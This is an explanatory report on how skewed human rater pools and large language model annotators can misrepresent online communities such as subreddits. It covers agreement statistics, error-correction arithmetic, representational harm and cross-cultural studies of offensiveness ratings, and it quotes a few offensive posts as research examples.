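# Biased language-model annotators and homogeneous rater pools in the study of online communities

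## What it means to label a community, and what representational harm is

Researchers who study online communities usually collect posts, have each one labelled as rude, supportive, hateful or expressive of some value, and describe the community by counting the labels. The labellers may be a few hired workers, the researchers themselves or, increasingly, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Every labeller applies some standard of what counts as rude or hateful, and the community's members may not share it. If one narrow group's standard decides all the labels, the description can misrepresent the community. Scholars of fairness in computing call this kind of damage representational harm. Studies disagree about how large the problem is.

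Suppose a researcher wants to know which of fifty Reddit communities are hostile. Each community, called a subreddit, is a discussion forum devoted to a single subject and run by volunteer moderators. The researcher samples 2,000 comments from each subreddit, 100,000 in all, and needs each one labeled "hostile" or "not hostile". The researcher then ranks the subreddits by their share of hostile comments.

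### From ratings to a gold label

An annotator, or rater, is any person or model that assigns labels. Crowd workers take small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and the researcher often knows little about them beyond their country and approval record. Trained annotators, typically students or the researchers themselves, work from a codebook of definitions and examples and cost much more. An LLM annotator is a model prompted to label a comment.

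People disagree about hostility, so careful researchers collect several ratings per comment. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) gives "get off the internet with your sensitive ass" as an example of bad behaviour on Reddit. Suppose two of three raters call this comment hostile and the third does not. A majority vote makes "hostile" the gold label, which the researcher will treat as correct. Researchers usually then discard the label distribution, two thirds against one third, and with it any sign that a reasonable reader saw the comment differently.

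Adjudication is the other common way to settle disagreements between annotators. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled each item independently, discussed their disagreements, and passed whatever they could not settle to a third. The final label is still a judgement by particular people. In *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of abuse detection, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) note that messages labelled as hate speech in one dataset would not count as hate speech under another dataset's definition. They also cite a re-examination of two widely used datasets that found 10 to 15 percent of the labels questionable.

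To show that labels are reliable, researchers report how far the raters agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, and it flatters. Say two raters each label the same 100 comments and each finds 10 hostile ones. They agree on 5 hostile comments and on 85 harmless ones, which makes 90 percent agreement. Yet two people who handed out ten "hostile" labels each at random would agree about 82 percent of the time, simply because most comments are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

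alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement, which is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 differ, is about 0.18, so alpha is 0.45. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can also be used with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

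Modest agreement between annotators is common even when the question looks factual. Kunilovskaya and colleagues asked twelve annotators, all academics or students, to record how published papers described their own annotation, and the annotators' agreement had an alpha of 0.585.

Neither kappa nor alpha shows whose standard the raters agreed on. If everyone in the rater pool (the set of people from whom a dataset's raters come) hears an in-joke as an insult, alpha will be high even though the community's members think the label is wrong. Without knowing who the raters were, a reader can only guess whose standard the labels reflect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported recruitment methods and the volume of annotation, but often omitted the raters' social background, how disagreements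 were handled, and the agreement values themselves.

### Why researchers turned to language models

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) did the most early on to make the case for using language models as annotators. Gilardi and his colleagues had political science students label 6,183 tweets and news articles from a codebook, then gave the same instructions to MTurk workers and to the version of ChatGPT current that spring. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average. Two crowd workers agreed with each other on 56 percent of texts, and two trained annotators on 79 percent. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91 percent, or 97 percent with the randomness turned down. A ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. At one label per item, the fifty subreddits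 would cost under $300 to label with ChatGPT and roughly $9,000 with MTurk.

Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the students, and only on texts to which both students had given the same label, so the test excluded contested cases. The agreement figure for ChatGPT compares one model with itself, which is a weaker test than comparing two people who worked separately. The tasks covered relevance, topic, framing and stance on a US internet law. They did not include judging whether a comment was hostile, where the reader's background can matter more.

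In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) describe LLMs as standard tools for content analysis across the social sciences and point to a project that classified 18 million tweets. They estimate that labelling 100,000 tweets on four questions costs about $337 with a mid-priced model, and under $50 if the researcher puts 25 tweets and all four questions into each prompt. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than two points of accuracy even with 100 tweets per prompt. At such prices, human labelling is reduced to checking a small sample. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, MTurk workers labelled 1,000 posts, about 1 percent of the collection, as a benchmark for the models' labels.

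Methodological opinion has mostly favoured LLM annotation. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on its use in computational social science and found 8 that argued against it. Many of the favourable papers called for rigorous validation. Practice appears looser. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight flagship journals and found 27 papers that used an LLM as a measuring instrument, for a total of 50 tasks. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and one gold standard covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. When authors did compare the model with a gold standard, they mostly reported percent agreement or a correlation, neither of which corrects for chance.

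For 29 of the 50 tasks, Desai and colleagues found no attempt to define the concept beyond a word or short phrase. One published prompt consists of the question "Is the following post offensive?" and an instruction to answer 1 or 0, with no definition of "offensive". A crowd worker given that question would rely on personal habit, whereas a model gives whatever answer its training has made most likely, and does so for all 100,000 comments.

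### Representational harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach divided the harms of automated systems into two kinds. Allocative (or allocational) harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job interview, from members of some group. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays the group. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) define it in *Language (Technology) is Power* as harm that arises when a system represents some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or "fails to recognize their existence altogether", and most later work repeats this definition.

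Representational harm is harder to observe than a material loss such as a refused loan, which has a date and an amount. It works through what people come to believe about a group, and so through the group's standing in society, as Katzman and colleagues (2023) put it in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. This can lead researchers to justify concern about portrayal by pointing to a later material loss. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found a number that did this without measuring the loss. They argue that this justification is unnecessary because beliefs about a way of speaking readily become beliefs about its speakers. A system that treats one group's language as ordinary and another's as offensive therefore already helps to keep the second group subordinate.

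*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's behaviour from the effect of that behaviour, both of which earlier work had called "harm". It reserves the word for the effect, defined as the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Under this definition, a false label on a subreddit is a behaviour, and whether it causes harm depends on who reads the result and what they come to think. Most experiments on biased annotation measure the behaviour. The argument that this behaviour leads to harm is usually plausible, but few studies test it.

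Labels can misrepresent a community in three ways. The simplest is that they describe it inaccurately. For example, if members of a subreddit greet each other with mock insults and raters take the insults at face value, the subreddit can be ranked among the most hostile.

Labels can also hide differences between communities. A blunt correction may be routine in a forum for programmers and a serious breach in one for people with depression. Raters who judge every blunt correction alike give the two forums the same score, so the ranking doesn't show the difference it was meant to measure. This resembles what Corvi and colleagues call erasure, which is portraying social groups as simpler or more alike than they are.

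The last form is treating one group's standard as neutral. This happens when a paper reports that 12 percent of a subreddit's comments are hostile without saying by whose standard. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes a kind of erasure that closely fits this case, in which a group loses its distinctiveness because someone assigns it the representations of another group, typically a dominant one. This can happen even when the ranking is roughly right, because the fault lies in presenting one group's view as neutral.

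Not every labelling error deserves so heavy a name. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, whose definition allows for classification labels as well as generated text, list six things that anyone alleging erasure has to specify. For the fifty subreddits they would run roughly as follows:

| What Liu and colleagues ask for | In the hostility study |
|---|---|
| The target: who or what disappears | A community's own sense of what is hostile |
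| The object of analysis: where it happens | The labels, and the ranking built on them |
| The base knowledge: what the object should reflect | The comments, and the conventions their readers share |
| The background conditions: an undesirable pattern that the labels would repeat | For example, a history of outsiders treating a group's speech as aggressive |
| The alternative: a better version for comparison | Labels from the community's members |
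| The de-emphasis: how the loss shows | Members' readings carry less weight than in the alternative |

The background conditions are the hardest requirement to meet. Members of a basketball forum may rightly complain of a bad measurement, but it is harder to name an injustice that the measurement prolongs. Corvi and colleagues do allow for hierarchies among subcultures, interest groups and supporters of sports teams, but say these have a more limited reach than hierarchies of race, gender or religion. The same error about r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a subreddit for funny posts by Black people, affects a group whose speech outsiders have long disparaged.

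### How far communities differ

All of this holds only if communities have different standards. If everyone on Reddit agreed about what is unacceptable, one careful rater could label all fifty subreddits.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, in which Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to tell removed comments from surviving ones. They then ran all 100 classifiers on all the removed comments to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed them. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers gave similar predictions into clusters. Three annotators read samples of the comments on which a cluster's classifiers agreed and named the norm that each group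 of comments broke.

They found norms at three scales. Eight were macro norms, shared across nearly the whole site, for which at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted that violations would be removed. These include norms against racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. Another 21 were meso norms, shared within clusters of subreddits. Moderators in a cluster of 22 subreddits that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians remove jokes and sarcasm, while hostility towards Muslims and immigrants showed up as a distinct violation in only one cluster, made up of three subreddits. The remaining 15 were micro norms, particular to one subreddit. On r/creepyPMs, a support forum, moderators remove comments that point out flaws in what an earlier poster wrote, although such criticism would be expected in a debating forum.

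For the hostility study, a single standard probably works nearly everywhere for slurs and messages urging someone to commit suicide. It is most likely to go wrong on disagreement, sarcasm and criticism. The evidence is indirect, though. The classifiers were useful but far from always right, averaging 71 percent on F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. A removal also doesn't show why the moderator deleted the comment, and moderators in some clusters delete comments that only say thank you, presumably as clutter. Differences in what moderators delete are therefore only a rough guide to differences in what members find hostile.

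The study's three annotators also faced the outsider's difficulty. For 32 of the 100 groups of comments, they could not work out which norm the comments had broken. Chandrasekharan and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including noise from the classifiers, missing conversational context and the annotators' lack of background knowledge about the subreddits.

Written rules, too, are partly shared and partly local. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, studied 100,000 subreddits and found rules that depend on each forum's context but share features across the site. To estimate how much antisocial behaviour there is on 97 popular subreddits, Park and colleagues counted violations of the eight macro norms and deliberately left out comments that broke only a local rule. This method applies the same standard to every subreddit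 but misses behaviour that only local rules forbid.

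## How one-sided labels distort the picture of a community

One misread joke does little harm to a study of 100,000 comments. But if most raters misread the same kind of joke, the error stays in the results, because counting and averaging cancel only scattered mistakes. Its effect on the final figures can mostly be worked out with arithmetic. For now, this report treats the members' own reading of a remark as the correct one.

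### Majority votes in a skewed pool

Suppose a remark strikes 60 percent of outsiders as rude but only 20 percent of a subreddit's members, and outsiders make up 90 percent of the rater pool. The chance that a randomly chosen rater says "rude" is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

Three raters produce the gold label "rude" if all three say it or exactly two do. Writing p for the chance that one rater says it, the probability is

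p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.176 + 0.414 = 0.59

Three members, each with a 0.2 chance of saying "rude", would produce that label only about 10 percent of the time.

Collecting more ratings, the natural response to a doubtful label, makes things worse here. With 101 raters from the same pool, "rude" wins about 89 percent of the time, while 101 members would almost never choose it. The belief that bigger groups judge better goes back to a theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Jury theorems*, an overview of such results, names competence and independence as two premises on which they often rest. In the simplest version, each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and voters must err separately. These raters do err separately, but each has only a 0.44 chance of giving the members' answer, so adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

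The skew has to be large for this to happen. In the example, the threshold is 75 percent outsiders, and below that share extra raters move the vote towards the members' view. On a general crowdsourcing platform, however, members of a small forum will rarely make up more than a quarter of the raters. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowd workers are demographically skewed in ways that vary by country (over 60 percent of US annotators are women, while men predominate in most of the world). It adds that people who commission the work often select raters on quality metrics and give little attention to what the raters know or have lived through.

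A skewed rater pool can also miss remarks that hurt members. If a remark hurts 60 percent of members and 20 percent of outsiders, three raters from the skewed pool label it rude about 15 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for three members.

Majority labels in real datasets match some raters' judgments more closely than others'. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters with the majority on eight tasks from three datasets. On many tasks, a significant proportion of raters had very low agreement with the majority label, between 0 and 0.4, and agreement could differ significantly between demographic groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modeled the rules behind different groups' safety labels and found that the majority vote's rules were closest to those of women, white raters, graduates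 and Gen Z, each the largest group in its category. The distortion is smaller when content is unambiguous. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), a study of two datasets on sexism, found that majority labels captured opinion well when the sexism was clear.

### Equal errors shrink real differences

Now suppose the labeller makes mistakes at the same rate in every subreddit. Its sensitivity is the share of hostile comments that it labels hostile, and its specificity is the share of harmless comments that it labels harmless. Hostile labels then come from two places. Hostile comments contribute the sensitivity times the true rate of hostility. Harmless comments contribute false alarms, at a rate of one minus the specificity. Adding the two gives

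observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this equation at Pinterest, where an LLM labels a daily sample of what users see. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, it reduces to

observed rate = 0.2 + 0.6 × true rate

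The measured gap between any two subreddits is therefore six tenths of the true gap. Subreddits with true hostility rates of 10 and 40 percent, for example, are measured at 26 and 44 percent, so a gap of 30 points appears as 18. The ranking stays the same, but the first subreddit looks more than twice as hostile as it is, and the second looks about 1.7 times as hostile as the first instead of four times.

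Faulty labels can hide small differences between subreddits. With 2,000 comments per subreddit and perfect labels, a gap between 10 percent in one subreddit and 13 percent in another is about three standard errors (the standard error measures the noise from sampling), so a researcher would almost certainly report it. The faulty labeller shrinks the gap to 1.8 points, about 1.3 standard errors, which most researchers would attribute to chance.

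False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Dobi and colleagues describe a violation that makes up 0.1 percent of views. A labeller that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless items would report nearly double the true figure, and about half of its detections would be false.

A researcher who knows the error rates can run the equation backwards, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

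true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the calm subreddit, this gives (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 10 percent, which is the correct rate. But researchers have to estimate the error rates by comparing the annotator's labels with gold labels. At Pinterest, specialists in the company's written policy supply the gold labels, which is appropriate because the company wants to measure breaches of that policy. If outsiders supply the gold labels in the hostility study, the corrected rates will reflect the outsiders' view of each subreddit, however large the validation sample.

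### Unequal errors invent differences

Differential error, meaning error at different rates in the groups under comparison, is more dangerous. Take two subreddits in which exactly 10 percent of comments are hostile, and a labeller that catches 80 percent of those in each. In a film forum it mistakes 5 percent of harmless comments for hostile ones. In a forum where friends trade mock insults it mistakes 20 percent. The observed rates are

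film forum: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5 percent

mock-insult forum: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 26 percent

The second forum now appears twice as hostile as the first, although the two are equally hostile. Even if the film forum's true rate were 15 percent, its measured rate would be about 16 percent, and it would still appear to be the less hostile forum.

Routine validation can miss this. A test sample with equal numbers of comments from both forums would give an accuracy of about 87 percent, which most readers would accept. Correcting with the average false positive rate from that sample, 12.5 percent, gives rates of 0 percent for the film forum and 20 percent for the other, which widens the false gap from 13.5 points to 20. The correction works only with separate error rates for each forum, so a study of fifty subreddits would need fifty validation samples.

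Labelling errors can push a regression result in any direction when they are differential, meaning related to the other variables. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, describe a widespread belief that labelling errors can only weaken a result, so that any effect that survives must be real. This belief holds for the simplest kind of regression when errors are unrelated to the other variables. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that regressions on machine labels require the errors to average zero in every combination of groups that the analysis compares.

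TeBlunthuis and colleagues showed the effect with Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores comments for toxicity. On 448,000 comments from news sites, Perspective agreed with human labels 92 percent of the time, but it was disproportionately likely to flag comments as toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Although the correlation between disclosure and this error was only 0.12, an analysis using Perspective's labels found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, while one using the human labels found no detectable relationship. The human labels also came from a pool of raters, so the comparison shows that the two sets of labels lead to different conclusions but is weaker evidence of which set is right. Of 48 earlier studies they reviewed, 85 percent reported measures of accuracy such as precision or recall, but only one study corrected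 for the errors.

An LLM's error rate does not always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether an LLM's disagreement with individual raters depended on the rater's demographic group. None of 21 tests on three datasets remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest gap was in one dataset, where the error rate was 0.38 for Black raters and 0.23 to 0.30 for other ethnic groups. These tests compared only groups of raters. An LLM could agree equally well with every group and still mislabel jokes more often in one forum than in another, particularly if few of the raters belonged to the first.

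### One model as a pool of one

A skewed human pool still contains some dissent. Of 101 raters in the first example, about ten would be members, and their votes would appear in the label distribution. A researcher who runs one LLM over the whole corpus is in effect using a single rater for all fifty subreddits. If the model's training leaves it leaning 56 to 44 towards "rude" on mock insults, and the researcher turns off the randomness in its answers, it will label practically all such remarks rude, and running it again will add almost no information.

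Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because Condorcet's other premise, independence, fails. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli then converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent voters:

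effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r at 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of extra models could raise it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time; independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes, so people share errors too, but less.

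More capable models still make many of the same errors as one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three averaged 92 percent accuracy on one benchmark, but their errors overlapped so much that the panel's effective size was equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled its effective size.

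Whether mixing developers helps is less clear. Kohli found models from the same developer only slightly more alike in their errors than models from different ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still outperformed each of its members. These studies are good evidence that models make the same mistakes, but none of their tasks involved hostility in a community, so they don't show whose reading of an in-joke the models share.

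### Agreement without validity

Labels are valid if they measure what the researcher set out to measure. Raters who share a misreading can agree perfectly on invalid labels. Suppose that a community's members read 10 of 100 comments as hostile, 20 as mock insults and 70 as bland. If every rater is an outsider who marks both the hostile comments and the mock insults as hostile, and the rest as not hostile, Krippendorff's alpha is 1, but two thirds of the hostile labels are wrong. Adding some members to the rater pool lowers alpha but makes the data more informative.

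Researchers can easily produce agreement among annotators by giving them detailed guidelines. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and works for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The guidelines raised agreement by replacing personal judgement with a common rule. High agreement is useful to a company enforcing that rule because it suggests that annotators have understood it. For a researcher who wants to know what a community finds hateful, it shows only that annotators can follow instructions, and those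 instructions may count mock insults as hateful even if the community doesn't.

Other annotation practices also raise agreement without making labels more accurate. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, found that researchers often treat low disagreement with other raters as a sign of a good annotator. If community members are a minority of the raters, selecting annotators this way would remove those members first. The review also describes badly paid workers who give the answer they think the client wants, because the client can refuse to pay. People who can see an LLM's labels while checking them tend to confirm any plausible suggestion, so the resulting agreement partly measures the model's influence on them.

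A single agreement score also gives little information about the kinds of mistakes a labeller makes. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates one-step errors on an ordered scale from larger ones. On a five-point scale of rudeness, a labeller that sometimes rates comments one point too high and a labeller that sometimes mistakes affection for abuse could match the gold labels equally often. The second is more likely to misrepresent a forum whose members regularly trade mock insults.

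### Communities that value abuse

On r/RoastMe, members post photographs of themselves for strangers to ridicule. Kasunic and Kaufman (2018), in *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, interviewed sixteen participants and analysed more than 230,000 comments. They found that people who posted photographs highly valued the scathing replies, and that the forum had definite norms, some of which made participants feel safer. Allison, Bussey and Sweller, in *‘I’m going to hell for laughing at this’*, describe the forum as a place where members reframe usually condemned behaviour as acceptable.

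A critic could fairly say that deferring to community norms excuses abuse wherever enough people enjoy it. If members are always right about whether their own community is hostile, then r/RoastMe is not hostile, but neither is a forum whose members express contempt for an ethnic minority and see nothing wrong with it.

The usual answer is that reporting a norm is different from endorsing it. A historian who explains which insults obliged a gentleman to duel need not approve of dueling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) similarly distinguishes the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality from the moral claim that people should tolerate what they disagree with. Many people think the first claim implies the second, but most philosophers disagree. The distinction holds even if some norms turn out to be universal.

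For the hostility study, this means recording separately whether members accept a comment, whom it is aimed at, and whether that person invited it. Members accept both a harsh reply on r/RoastMe and a slur in the other forum, but the target of the reply invited it, while the slur demeans people who did not. A researcher can report both accurately and still condemn the slur.

Using only members as raters has limits. Members disagree among themselves, and Kasunic and Kaufman found lingering worry on r/RoastMe about emotional or psychological harm. In the opening example, a fifth of the members found the remark rude, but a majority vote among members would almost always omit their view. The people most hurt by a forum's habits may also have left, and a sample of current members would then miss them.

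The vocabulary also causes difficulty. "Rude" is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that it both describes conduct and expresses disapproval, as The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* explains. "Rude by the members' standard" is a description, but if a paper shortens this to "rude", readers will take it as the researcher's own verdict.

The separation no longer holds once labels also decide what moderators remove. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when raters describe an item's features and a rule turns those descriptions into decisions. They used invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some crowd workers said only whether certain features were present, while others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Workers who judged the rule directly were less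 likely to find a violation, by under 8 percentage points for comments and 15 to 20 for meals and pets. Models trained on the descriptive labels over-predicted violations in all four settings. Labels collected to describe a forum would therefore make its moderation somewhat stricter than people intend, even if everyone agreed on the rule.

Moderators also have to choose whose norm to follow when they remove a comment or leave it up, a choice that researchers can avoid. The members' approval is a much better reason for leaving up an invited insult than for leaving up an attack on outsiders. Moderators and researchers often use the same tool. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that forums use Perspective for moderation while researchers use it for measurement. If moderators delete what the tool flags, its standard has already shaped the comments that researchers later collect and score with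 it.

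## Experiments that give the same text to raters of different backgrounds

A skewed rater pool matters only if people of different backgrounds label the same remark differently. To test this, researchers give the same texts to many raters, record each rater's country, gender, age, politics or moral values, and compare the labels. They usually recruit raters from the general public rather than for belonging to the group under discussion, so the results mainly show how outsiders differ from one another.

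### Separating the rater from the text

Two raters can give different scores for reasons that have nothing to do with their groups. One may have received a nastier batch of comments, and the other may be strict about everything. The usual statistical model therefore splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + text effect + rater effect + group effect + remainder

The text effect is how far a text's typical rating is above or below the overall average. The rater effect is one person's tendency to score high or low. The group effect is what raters from the same group, such as a country, still have in common after the model accounts for the other two effects. To estimate all three, researchers need several raters per text and several texts per rater.

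Leaving out the rater effect makes group differences look more certain than they are. Suppose that each person rates 50 comments, and that personal habits account for a fifth of the variation left over once the model has allowed for the texts. Fifty ratings from one strict person are worth much less than one rating from each of fifty people, and the standard error of a group difference should grow by a factor of

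√(1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2) = 3.3

A gap that seemed decisive, at four standard errors from zero, is only 1.2 standard errors from zero once the model includes a rater effect, and chance could easily produce a difference of 1.2 standard errors. Studies have often omitted this effect. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) lists three earlier regression studies of harmful language, none of which included it.

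### Political and racial attitudes

Some of the largest differences are between raters with different beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans recruited through MTurk to score each of 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black but had no swearing, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were in African American English (AAE), a family of dialects common among Black Americans; one begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". The last five had swearing but didn't insult any group, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt".

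The raters then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Sap and colleagues correlated the answers with each rater's average score for each kind of post. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts, scored for racism | AAE posts, scored for racism | Swearing, scored for offensiveness |
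|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |

The first correlation is large for research of this kind. Squaring it gives about 0.33, so racist beliefs account for roughly a third of the variation in raters' average scores for the anti-Black posts. The correlations with AAE are very small.

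Raters' politics can raise or lower scores depending on the text. Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals towards anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing, so a researcher can't correct for their politics by adding a fixed amount to every score. In the study of fifty subreddits, a mostly conservative pool would tend to understate hostility where racist remarks are common and overstate it where members swear a lot. This differential error can change the order in which the subreddits rank.

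The strongest result is partly circular, because one of the anti-Black posts asserts that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and a rater who denies racial inequality on the questionnaire already partly agrees with that post. Five posts of each kind are also too few to represent racist speech or a dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters, in which two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters scored each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores, but political leaning alone no longer had a significant effect on the scores for those posts. However, conservatives scored AAE posts, some of which now contained swearing or slurs, as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

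Ideology can also affect ratings only in combination with another trait. Maurer and colleagues re-analysed ratings of 3,556 social media comments by 1,385 raters from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Neither politics nor any other trait had a clear effect by itself. But older conservatives gave lower hate scores than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger liberals, and averaging over all ages would hide both patterns.

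### Country and moral values

People who share a language can read the same post differently. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built a dataset called CREHate from 1,580 posts and the labels of 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country labelled each post as hate or not hate, and the majority answer became that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2 percent of posts.

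Local knowledge seems to make raters more likely to label some posts as hate and less likely to label others that way. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled a comment containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hate. Majorities in Singapore and the United States, where the word is less familiar, did not. Another post, "The attitude of Malays being 'holier than thou' is kinda sickening", counted as hate in Australia and Britain but not in Singapore, where it came from. Singapore is multi-ethnic, and its label doesn't show what Malay residents thought of the post.

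The 56.2 percent figure overstates the importance of nationality, because any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts. To measure this ordinary disagreement, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random pairs of groups from all 25 labels for each post. The random groups agreed on about 81 percent of posts, and groups from different countries agreed on 78.8 percent on average, so nationality lowered agreement by only about two points. It mattered more for some pairs of countries. Raters from South Africa and Singapore agreed on 74.0 percent, far below the range for random groups, while raters from Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7 percent.

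Singapore's low agreement with the other countries has more than one possible cause. Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through a different platform from everyone else. The Singaporeans also agreed less among themselves, with an alpha of 0.34 compared with 0.46 for the Americans. This makes their majority labels noisier, and noisier labels match other countries' labels less often even if the underlying standards are the same. When two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts, the most common reason they recorded was sarcasm, which outsiders reading Reddit also have trouble with.

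*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger dataset, in which 4,309 people in 21 countries judged 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale of offensiveness. Each comment had at least three raters from each of eight world regions. One comment complains about transgender athletes and ends "This was unheard of only a short 20 years ago." Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere (China and several other Asian countries) did not.

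In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), the average score was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere. Scores differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The differences remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and social status. Giving half of the raters a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

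Part of the gap may come from how people use a rating scale. Raters could answer that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6 percent of comments, compared with 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People probably differ in how willing they are to admit confusion, since Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood the English less well. They may similarly differ in how willing they are to choose "extremely offensive".

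The D3CODE raters also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, including "care", a concern with protecting others from emotional and physical harm. A rater who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The country's average for care had no significant effect. Raters' moral values therefore help predict how their ratings differ from those of other people in the same country.

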